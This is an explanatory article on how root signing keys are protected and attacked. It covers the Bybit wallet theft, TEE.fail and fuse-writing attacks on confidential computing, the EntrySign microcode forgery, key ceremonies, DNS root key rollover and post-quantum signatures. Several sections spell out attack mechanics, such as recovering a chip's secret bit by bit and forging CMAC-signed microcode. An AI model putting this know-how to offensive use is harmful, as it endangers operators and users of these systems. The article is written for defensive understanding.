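A signer could have caught the switch on a hardware wallet, the small device that holds the signer's key, because some models display the fields of the transaction they are about to sign. But most of those fields are long strings of letters and digits, and the most important difference was a 1 instead of a 0 in the operation type field. Even the 1 could have looked normal, because Bybit had made a legitimate transfer of the same type in January. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device.

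More signers would have helped only a little. If each had an independent 10% chance of spotting the switch, three signers would have caught it 27% of the time and five signers 41% of the time. The real improvement would probably have been smaller, because the signers were all looking at the same web page.

A better defence is to compare the request with a copy that came by another route, as Verisign's representative does at IANA's ceremonies. A Bybit signer could have worked out the expected transaction on a separate computer and compared it with what the device's screen showed.

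Rivas and colleagues also recommend a simpler wallet that can only send money, so that no signature can give away control of it. A chip maker could similarly use a signing program that accepts only certificates for intermediate keys with an expected name and expiry date.

Firmware is harder to protect this way, because nobody can read through a firmware file during a ceremony. If an intruder has altered the computer that builds the firmware, the developers will bring the hash of the malicious version, so it will match the file. The owner can guard against this by having several people build the firmware from reviewed source code on separate computers, and signing only if their hashes match.

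### Reading keys from a server's memory

A server's memory chips are separate from its processor, so data travels between them along wires on the motherboard. Confidential computing encrypts this data, but in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with cheap equipment could tap the wires and work out secret keys. The attack is called TEE.fail, after *trusted execution environments*, the protected areas in which confidential workloads run.

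Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The main component is an *interposer*, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot and copies the signals between them to a recording instrument. One version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, puts the attack time at three minutes.

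The attack works because server processors use *deterministic* encryption, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same result. An eavesdropper can't read the data but can tell when it repeats. Intel's earlier protected environments on ordinary PCs used stronger encryption, but they covered only a few hundred megabytes of memory. The same method would slow down a server with a terabyte of memory.

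To make a digital signature, the processor works through a secret number a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to look up a value in a table. Chuang and colleagues recorded what each table entry looked like when encrypted, then watched which entries the processor fetched. If the table has 16 entries, each fetch reveals four bits of the secret number, and 64 fetches reveal all 256 bits. An attacker can calculate the private key from that number, and the researchers needed to watch only one signature to do so.

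They used this method to extract an Intel *provisioning certification key*, which certifies the keys that sign one machine's attestation reports, from a machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With it, they could forge reports on any computer and present them as coming from a protected Intel server. They didn't need Intel's root key because Intel had already certified the key they extracted.

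The researchers never extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the GPU's signing key as inaccessible to software, and TEE.fail is consistent with that. The researchers instead exploited the fact that nothing in a GPU's report ties it to a particular virtual machine. An attacker can pass the verifier's nonce to a genuine GPU in another computer and submit the report it returns. The researchers used such a report, along with a forged one for the Intel processor, to run a chatbot with no protection while its users' checks succeeded. In the earlier example of a rented server, the key broker would have released the model's weights.

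### Who has physical access

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had come out the month before. Both used interposers on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. BadRAM, an attack from 2024, altered a memory module's record of its own size. The processor then acted as if it had twice as much memory as it did, so two addresses led to the same place and an attacker could reach protected data through the unguarded one.

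Chip makers regard these physical attacks as outside what they promised to protect against. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. It gives the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for leaving another memory attack unfixed. Intel told Goodin that full protection would make servers considerably more expensive, and it told the researchers that an update couldn't change the memory encryption of existing processors. NVIDIA replied that physical controls reduce the risk.

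Those answers are reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, who would have trouble getting into a well-run data centre, but much weaker if the attacker is the company that owns the server, which has physical access and controls the operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of these environments as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever controls the data. Goodin also found that NVIDIA claimed its technology protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

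For current hardware, the most practical defence is for verifiers to keep a list of processors known to be in secure buildings and reject all others. Secret Network, a blockchain service that WireTap had broken, switched to an approved list and stopped admitting new machines. Apple's ledger of its hardware at Google could serve the same purpose. But a list can't protect against a dishonest employee in an approved building. Goodin also notes that it is unclear whether a government could compel a cloud company to attack its own servers.

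Verifiers also have to be sure they are connected to the machine on the list. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, that tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None of them prevented an attack in which a client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. This is a serious problem for any defence that relies on such a link, including some uses of a second root of trust.

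### Extracting a key with software alone

TEE.fail requires opening the server, but Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted a chip's deepest secret using only software. They attacked Milan, AMD's first processor generation to support the current form of confidential computing.

Each Milan chip has a 256-bit secret in its fuses and derives its report-signing key by hashing that secret repeatedly. The chip gives older firmware a value it has hashed more times. Since nobody can reverse a hash, an attacker who breaks into old firmware can't calculate the key for a newer version. The protection fails if an attacker obtains the original secret, because they can calculate the key for every version from it.

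The researchers first used a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. That code could not read the secret, because the chip blocks access to those fuses soon after starting up. But AMD had left the fuses writable. Writing can only change a 0 to a 1, yet that is enough to recover the secret.

The attacker writes a 1 to the first bit of the chip's secret, restarts the server and checks whether its report-signing key has changed. If it has, the bit was originally 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole secret, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes per restart. The chip's secret is then all ones, so the chip can no longer produce its original key. The attacker now can, and AMD has no obvious reason to stop issuing certificates for that key.

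In a faster version of the attack, the researchers wrote the hash of their own public key into fuses that AMD had provided for custom keys. The chip then accepted firmware they had signed and given the highest possible version number, and gave that firmware the secret. This replaced the root of trust in that one chip, so its firmware no longer had to be signed with AMD's private key.

AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depended on the older flaw. Shen and Qin recommend that designers block writes to the secret fuses and remove the option for custom keys. They also found that the chip had an error check on the secret that would have limited the attack, but AMD had left it switched off. Customers with Milan servers can't add any of these protections, but they can reject chips whose secrets they know have leaked, or require a newer generation.

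Newer generations have also had flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud company misdirects memory traffic while the server starts up. The company could then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack required no physical access and had a 100% success rate. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for the affected Zen 5 products, so in this case customers can insist on updated firmware.

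In 2026 a researcher known as Kate found that she could write to locked fuses on the chip inside NVIDIA's A100, an older AI processor, by briefly disturbing its power supply during start-up. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that the AI model GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board she used. Kate used the flaw to unlock disabled memory on cheap cards, and there is no sign that she obtained or replaced a signing key. But NVIDIA can do little about chips it has already sold, and anyone who relies on a fuse to identify a root key assumes that nobody else can write to that fuse.

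### When the chip accepts a forgery

In March 2025, researchers at Google published the details of EntrySign, a flaw that let them write their own microcode for AMD processors. Malicious microcode can undermine everything else that runs on the processor. The processor checks AMD's signature before it loads a microcode update, and the researchers got past this check without AMD's private key.

If an attacker can produce a second file with the same hash as a signed one, the signature is valid for both. A proper hash function prevents this. Openwall (2025) quotes Google's explanation that AMD had instead used CMAC, a function designed to let two parties who share a secret key confirm that nobody else has altered their messages. CMAC offers no protection against someone who has the key.

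CMAC divides a file into 16-byte blocks and processes them in order. If c is the result so far and m is the next block, the new result is:

c′ = E(c ⊕ m)

E stands for encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. Someone with the key can also decrypt, which is written D. To make the new result equal any target t, they choose the block

m = D(t) ⊕ c

The final block involves a small extra adjustment, which is easy to calculate with the same key. An attacker could therefore write a malicious file and calculate one 16-byte block of filler that gives it the same result as a file AMD had signed. This takes a fraction of a second, while finding a match for a good 256-bit hash would take longer than the age of the universe.

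AMD's CMAC key was an example key from the documentation of NIST, the US standards agency, according to TechSpot's *Google researchers uncover critical security flaw*. A contributor to the oss-sec mailing list's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* argues convincingly that using a published key made little difference. The researchers apparently had the key before they realised where it came from, so any other fixed key would have led to the same result. AMD's mistake was to choose a function whose security depended on a secret, then build that secret into its processors.

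Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. An attacker needs administrator rights, which the operator of a rented server has. A full fix requires new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. AMD raised the version number of the corrected software, so customers who use attestation can refuse servers that haven't installed it. Customers with Milan processors have less protection, because an attacker who has extracted a chip's secret can report any version number.

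Google's Titan chip might not have helped, because it checks the firmware in a server's memory chip at start-up, and an administrator can also load microcode after the server is running. The best defence would have been for outside cryptographers to review AMD's design before the company built it into chips, since misuse of CMAC is the sort of error a specialist would recognise. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra allow that kind of review.

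### An order to sign

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone 5C that one of them had used. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into it.

The FBI wanted to try every passcode, but the phone's software imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and might erase the phone's data after ten of them. The judge ordered Apple to provide software that removed both obstacles and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. At about 80 milliseconds per guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 13 minutes.

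The FBI could perhaps have written such software itself, but an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, so the order mentioned a signed file. The order also let Apple tie the software to that one phone. Apple refused, arguing among other things that the government would soon ask for the same help with other phones. The FBI withdrew on 28 March, after someone else had found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile turned down a similar request in a drug case.

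Dividing control among several employees gives little protection against such an order. They all work for the company that received it, and a quorum that refused would put the company in contempt of court. Police with a warrant can seize a share from a bank box, but they would hardly need to, because a judge can order the key's owner to use it. A chip maker might be ordered to sign firmware that copies out a foreign customer's model weights, and it might not be allowed to tell anyone.

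Holders in different countries would make compulsion harder, provided that no one country had enough of them to use the key. The customer could also hold a key. Chabaud (2022), in *Setting Hardware Root-of-Trust from Edge to Cloud, and How to Use it*, explains that the Open Compute Project's requirements let a device's owner replace the firmware-signing key after buying it. A government would then have to compel the owner instead of the manufacturer. This suits a company with its own data centre, but not somebody who rents a server, because the server's owner could install their own key and sign any firmware. The custom-key fuses on Milan chips were dangerous for much the same reason.

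### Compromise before the ceremony

An attacker who tampers with the equipment or software before a key ceremony can compromise it even if the participants follow the script exactly and seal every bag. The HSM might generate a key that the attacker can predict, or it might sign an extra certificate.

Chabaud warns that altered firmware could make an HSM copy its secret keys to an external connection. He adds that somebody who intercepts a device during shipment may have days to work on it, far longer than an intruder in a guarded room would have. A dishonest developer at the manufacturer could alter the firmware without intercepting the device. Keeping the HSM offline still helps, because an attacker has to get the copied key out of the room, but an attacker who can predict the key doesn't need to get it out.

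Audits reduce these risks unevenly. A review of a few hundred lines of ceremony script can be thorough, and the one CalyxOS commissioned did find problems. A certificate for an HSM covers only the threats its evaluators considered. Chabaud mentions a certified type of device that turned out to need better protection against changes to its firmware, and the Infineon chips with the ROCA flaw had been certified twice. An accounting firm such as EY mostly checks whether people followed the procedures, which they can do correctly even with a compromised device.

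Reproducible software, like the CalyxOS disc image, lets outsiders check a finished program against its source code. OPAQUE told Help Net Security that two independent builds of its software for protecting model weights matched across all 5,948 files. If someone altered the finished program, as Bybit's attackers did with Safe{Wallet}'s page, the altered file wouldn't match. The comparison only helps if the signers make it before running the program. Rivas and colleagues think a browser set to accept only the known version of the script would have stopped the theft, as long as the attackers couldn't change the rest of the page.

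Reproducible builds don't reveal flaws in the source code, because every rebuild reproduces them. Outsiders also can't use them to check the firmware in most HSMs, because the manufacturers keep it private. An owner worried about that firmware can require signatures from HSMs made by two different manufacturers, as described earlier.

### Publishing every signature

A *public log of signatures* lets the owner notice that somebody has copied a root key. Every time the owner signs a certificate or a piece of firmware, they add an entry to a list that anyone can read. Devices accept a signature only with proof that it is on the list. A thief with a copy of the key therefore has to publish each forgery, and the owner can find it by comparing the list with the records of their signing ceremonies.

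The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole list. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that one entry is in a list of about a million, the operator supplies the 20 hashes needed to recalculate the final one, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes. The owner can attach it to the firmware file, so a chip with no internet connection can check it.

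A dishonest operator could show a device one list and the public another. To prevent this, independent witnesses can sign the final hash after confirming that the list has only grown since they last looked, and devices can require signatures from, say, three of five witnesses. The witnesses' own keys also need protection, but a thief would have to steal three of them as well as the root key.

Logs are weaker against a thief who needs only one signature. Bybit's attackers took control of the wallet in a single transaction, and an alarm a minute later would have been too late. To leave time to respond, a device could refuse any log entry less than a week old. That delay might be unacceptable for an urgent firmware patch, but it would cause almost no trouble for a new intermediate certificate, which an owner may issue once every few years. A log with a waiting period therefore suits a root key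 particularly well.

A log would also make it harder for a government to secretly order a company to sign software. The government could require the company to log the software too, but outsiders would then see an unexplained entry. They might learn little from it, because a hash doesn't reveal what a program does. For Private Cloud Compute, Apple also publishes the software images behind the logged hashes, so researchers can examine what its servers run.

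The main obstacle is that the device must require proof of logging. Apple could build this check into the software on its users' phones. But a chip whose read-only code checks only one signature will accept an unlogged forgery for as long as it is in service.

### Attackers and controls

The table assumes that each control works as intended. The first four rows concern theft or unauthorised use of the root key. The last four concern false signatures obtained by any means, including deceiving the holders. "Supplier" means whoever makes the HSM or the ceremony's computer and software, "state" means a government that can give the key's owner legal orders, and "burglar" means someone who breaks into a single building. Someone who extracts a device key or exploits a flaw like EntrySign doesn't need the root key, and a second root is the only one of these controls that would hinder them.

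| Control | Remote intruder | Burglar | Lone insider | Colluding insiders | Supplier | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline HSM | Stopped | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Unaffected |
| Quorum to use the key | Made harder | Made harder | Stopped | Made harder | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Guarded room, alarms and sealed bags | Unaffected | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Unaffected | Unaffected |
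| Backup shares in separate places, ideally in several countries | Unaffected | Stopped | Stopped | Made harder | Unaffected | Made harder |
| Checking the file against an outside copy | Made harder | Unaffected | Made harder | Made harder | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Reproducible ceremony software | Made harder | Unaffected | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Unaffected |
| Public log that devices check | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder |
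| Second root from another company | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder |

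## Replacing, revoking and destroying a root key

The owner of a root key can create a replacement in an afternoon, but every device that checks signatures needs the new public key before the owner retires the old private one. Each device also needs evidence that the new key is genuine, which the owner usually provides by signing it with the old key. A device that never receives the signed key will reject genuine signatures made with the new one.

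Most owners will eventually have to replace a root key. A thief may have copied it, or the equipment that holds it may be wearing out. Age alone is also a reason, because the longer a key stays in use, the longer attackers have to try to break it (Huston, 2026, *Rolling the Root Key*).

### Keys in software and keys in silicon

A phone or browser keeps its trusted roots in software, so its maker can replace one with an ordinary update. But nobody can change a public key in a chip's read-only memory, and a chip can burn an intact fuse but can't restore a burnt one.

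Chip designers can build in spare keys. On a Caliptra chip, the fuses hold a hash that covers a list of the manufacturer's public keys. The list has room for four conventional keys and 32 keys designed to resist quantum computers, and each key has a fuse bit that disables it. To retire a stolen key, the manufacturer signs new firmware with a spare, distributes it, and has each chip burn the stolen key's bit once the new firmware is running. If a chip burned the bit while its server had only the old firmware, the server would not start again.

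This method protects only the chips that receive the update. A dishonest server owner can refuse it, and a chip in a warehouse will accept the stolen key until someone installs the new firmware. If a chip lets its firmware burn these fuses, a thief could also act first by signing firmware that disables the spare keys.

Old firmware needs a separate defence, because its signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in it. Google gives Titan's firmware a security version number and raises it with every fix. Google Cloud explains that a Titan chip can prove its firmware's version number, so Google's network can identify servers with outdated firmware. Some chips also store a minimum version number in fuses and won't run firmware with a lower one. Version numbers don't stop someone who has stolen the signing key, because the thief can give malicious firmware any number.

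### The change of 11 October 2026

The public half of the domain name system's root key is stored in software on the *resolvers* that internet providers and companies run to look up names for their users. ICANN had replaced the root key only once before. It postponed that change from October 2017 to October 2018 because resolvers were sending contradictory reports about which keys they trusted. Wessels and Arends (2026), of Verisign and ICANN, recall that some software developers had also not yet added the new key.

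The second change took more than two years. IANA generated the new key in Virginia in spring 2024 and copied it to the California site. It put the public key on its website in July 2024 and in the DNS in January 2025, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026). From then on, resolvers downloaded a list that contained both keys and a signature made with the old one.

A resolver that finds a new key in a validly signed list trusts it only if the key is still there after 30 days. A thief who used a stolen root key to introduce a key of their own would therefore have to deceive the same resolver for a month. Most of the resolvers that report their keys added the new one in February 2025, as soon as the 30 days were over. After about 500 days, more than 95% had it.

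IANA waited another 20 months after February 2025 because some resolvers can't add a key this way. Their operators have to enter it by hand or wait for a new version of the software, which can take months or years, according to ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). The long overlap also gave IANA a standby key. If someone had stolen the old key in late 2025, IANA could have switched early to the new key, which most resolvers already trusted.

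IANA also prepared for the switch to go wrong. Its logs from the August 2026 ceremony list one set of signatures for changing to the new key and others for keeping the old key or going back to it. Verisign could therefore have reversed the change without waiting for another ceremony. Two commenters on ICANN's plans for the next change worried that somebody might misuse such reserve signatures. ICANN replied that it already had controls for handling them but would consider the concern.

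The new key began signing at 14:00 UTC on 11 October. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found a few small failures. An administrator reported that emails were stuck because mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware recognised only the old key. Owners can fix such devices with an update or, as a last resort, turn off the signature check.

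IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. It will publish a list, signed with both the old and new keys, that marks the old key as revoked. A resolver that receives this list will stop trusting the old key at once. Revocation is the first step that IANA cannot reverse. IANA has to keep the old private key safe until it has made the revocation signatures, because a resolver accepts a revocation only if it is signed with the key being revoked.

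Some resolvers will probably miss the revocation. IANA revoked the first root key in 2019, yet about 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still had it in 2026.

### Three HSMs with three different keys

An owner who installs a new key in several HSMs has to make sure they all receive the same one. On 5 May 2026, DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, was making a routine change to one of its signing keys. Its software generated a different key for each of three HSMs, instead of generating one key and loading it into all of them, and gave all three keys the same identification number (DENIC, *Final Report*, 2026).

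DENIC had published the public key for only one of the HSMs, so only about a third of the new signatures were valid. For about three hours, many people could not reach .de websites, including some sites that did not use signatures. DENIC had not found the error in testing because its test system had only one HSM. Its monitoring tools detected the invalid signatures, but nobody intervened in time because of a fault in handling the alerts.

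DENIC could correct its mistake the same night, which a chip maker might be unable to do. Before production starts, a chip maker could have every HSM sign a test file, then check each signature against the public key.

### The root key that nobody used

The root key that took over in October 2026 was IANA's second attempt at a replacement. In March 2023, the manufacturer of IANA's HSMs announced that it would stop selling them within a year (Ultra Intelligence & Communications, *KeyperPLUS Hardware Security Module*, 2023). IANA was about to generate its next root key in one of these devices and expected to use it from about 2025 to 2029 (IANA, *Root Zone KSK HSM Update*, 2023).

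These HSMs could back up a key for use in another device of the same model, but not in a different manufacturer's HSM. IANA could therefore use the new key only while it had working devices of a discontinued model. IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans* explains that it generated the key anyway to keep the option of using it, but did not immediately add the key's fingerprint to its published list. IANA never put the 2023 key into service. In 2024 it bought HSMs from another company, Thales, and generated a new key in them.

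The new HSMs also needed new credentials. The plan in ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) required all seven recovery share holders and all seven of the Virginia site's crypto officers to attend in person. Verisign had the same discontinued HSMs, but it replaces its intermediate keys every three months anyway. It planned to start signing with Thales devices on 1 July 2025 and prepared a way to switch back, according to *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025).

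Another weakness of the old HSMs was their batteries, which the manufacturer expected to last only five to ten years. These HSMs needed constant power to detect tampering while switched off. ICANN therefore wanted a device that could keep its key for long periods without power. The Thales HSM has a lower security rating, which does not require tamper monitoring when the device is off. ICANN argued that if an intruder reached the HSMs, ICANN would respond in the same way with either type. That is reasonable if the alarms work, but the old type gave more protection against an unnoticed burglary.

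A chip maker whose chips accept only one root key could not replace it as IANA did. It could stockpile HSMs, or choose a model that can export an encrypted copy of the key to another manufacturer's device. Exporting gives a thief another way to get the key, but the risk is probably worth taking for an irreplaceable key if a quorum must approve each export. Spare keys need the same care, because a company may not discover that one is unusable until the main key has been stolen.

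### Destroying old keys and old HSMs

IANA's policy requires staff to keep a replaced key for 30 days, then destroy it at the next ceremony at each site without keeping an archive copy. Staff delete the key from the HSM and confirm the deletion. If they need new backups, they make ones that contain only current keys, and they destroy the old backups. The 2024 plan schedules the destruction for the second quarter of 2027 in Virginia and the third quarter in California. Staff will destroy the unused 2023 key at the same time.

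To retire an HSM, staff erase it, trigger its tamper response and confirm that it has reset. Under IANA's procedure, they can then physically destroy the device in case the erasure was incomplete.

Crushing an HSM may not destroy all the data on it. In February 2018, ICANN hired a company that destroys hard disks to break an HSM at a ceremony. ICANN had decided against a shredder because it could have filled the small, crowded room with toxic dust. Instead, the company used a press with a force of 12,000 pounds to punch through the part that stores the keys. The HSM no longer worked, but the cores of some chips were mostly intact, so APNIC's *Destroying the Root DNSSEC Hardware Security Module* (2018) concluded that the press could not guarantee the destruction of the data. The risk was small because staff had already erased the device. *Destroying HSMs* (Duero, 2018) describes another precaution,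 mixing the broken parts of the HSMs in one bag and taking them back to ICANN.

IANA destroyed two HSMs in Virginia in April 2026, according to *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), and two more in California in August. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that one of the Virginia devices had entered service in May 2019, about seven years before it was destroyed.

A chip maker has a harder time deciding whether to destroy a retired key if some of its chips still accept it. Once the key is destroyed, nobody can steal it, but the company also can't sign a fix for chips that recognise no other key. Any copy the company doesn't know about would still exist.

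### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from its public key. As with ROCA, keeping the private key in a safe would not prevent this. A chip made today may still be running in ten years, so its maker needs to install a quantum-resistant public key before the chip leaves the factory.

A mathematical discovery could also break a signature scheme, perhaps with less warning. ICANN's root key uses RSA with the hash function SHA-256. ICANN still considered this scheme secure in May 2026, and in October it put another RSA key into service. Chip designers can reduce the risk by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both schemes. Caliptra and OpenTitan support this.

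The domain name system is moving to quantum-resistant keys more slowly. ICANN plans to generate an elliptic-curve root key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029, but a quantum computer could break either one. ICANN chose elliptic curves partly because their signatures are short. It wants almost all answers from the root servers to fit within 1,232 bytes, and the quantum-resistant signatures that Caliptra and OpenTitan use are by themselves larger than that.

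During the change to elliptic curves, the root servers will send both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures for about two years. To make room, Verisign will shorten its RSA intermediate keys from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. Critics estimated that this would reduce the keys' strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96, making them between 65,000 and 4 million times easier to break. ICANN accepts this because attackers have only about 110 days to work on each key. A root key fixed in a chip for ten years would need a much larger security margin.

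### How restoring a backup can enable forgery

One of Caliptra's quantum-resistant schemes, LMS, relies only on a hash function. It is built from *one-time keys*, each of which can safely sign only one message.

Suppose the signer wants to sign one digit between 0 and 15. They choose a secret random number and hash it 15 times, and the final result is the public key. To sign the digit 9, they reveal the result after nine hashes. A verifier hashes it six more times and checks that this gives the public key.

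Anyone who sees that signature can hash it once more to sign a 10, but they can't reverse the hash to sign an 8. To prevent forgers from raising a digit, the signer also signs a checksum, which goes down whenever a digit of the message goes up. A forger who raised a digit would therefore have to reverse a hash somewhere in the checksum.

With Caliptra's settings, a signature covers 48 digits of the message's hash and three digits of checksum. If the signer uses the same one-time key for two files, a forger can start from the lower of the two signed digits in each position and hash forward to sign any higher digit. The forger then makes small changes to a malicious file until each of its 51 digits is at least as high as the lower signed digit in that position. This would probably take billions of attempts, which a modern computer could complete in minutes or hours.

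An LMS key therefore contains many one-time keys, and the signer keeps a counter of how many they have used. Caliptra's settings provide 32,768, enough for one signature a day for almost 90 years. Cryptographers call such a scheme *stateful* because its security depends on the counter.

A backup also contains the counter as it was when the copy was made. Suppose a company backs up its key in January, when the next unused one-time key is number 100. It signs ten files during the year, then its HSM fails and it restores the backup. The HSM now signs the next file with number 100, which it has already used. Anyone who has both files signed with that number can start working on a forgery, although nobody stole the key and everybody at the ceremony followed the script. Two sites with copies of the same key could also reuse a number without any equipment failing.

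NIST SP 800-208, published in 2020, requires the HSM to generate the LMS key itself and never export the private part. Before releasing a signature, the HSM must also record that it has used the one-time key, so that a power cut can't cause it to use the same one twice.

The NIST rule excludes the backups described earlier, including an encrypted copy in a bank and a key divided into shares. To prepare for a fire, the owner has to generate separate keys in HSMs at several sites. The chip can then store all the public keys, and Caliptra has 32 places for them. NIST also describes a two-level version, in which a key in one HSM certifies keys in the others, but the chip has to be able to check both levels. Either way, each site has a working HSM, which belongs in a guarded facility rather than a bank box.

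### The schemes that Caliptra and OpenTitan use

OpenTitan avoids the counter by using SLH-DSA. It is also built from hashes, but has so many internal keys that the signer can choose one unpredictably with little risk of a harmful repeat. Caliptra's second generation adds ML-DSA, which relies on a different mathematical problem and doesn't need a counter either. Owners can back up and split keys for both schemes in the usual ways.

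| Scheme | Used by | Signature size (bytes) | Designed to resist quantum computers | Safe to restore from an old backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048 bits | DNS root key | 256 | No | Yes |
| ECDSA P-256 (elliptic curve) | OpenTitan, and the planned DNS root key | 64 | No | Yes |
| ECDSA P-384 (elliptic curve) | Caliptra | 96 | No | Yes |
| LMS | Caliptra | 1,620 | Yes | No |
| ML-DSA-87 | Caliptra, second generation | 4,627 | Yes | Yes |
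| SLH-DSA-128s | OpenTitan | 7,856 | Yes | Yes |

LMS has the smallest quantum-resistant signatures in the table, but size matters much less for firmware than for the DNS. Choosing SLH-DSA instead adds about six kilobytes to a firmware file that may be several megabytes long. That small increase is worth accepting for a root key that has to remain usable for decades, because an SLH-DSA key can be restored from a backup.
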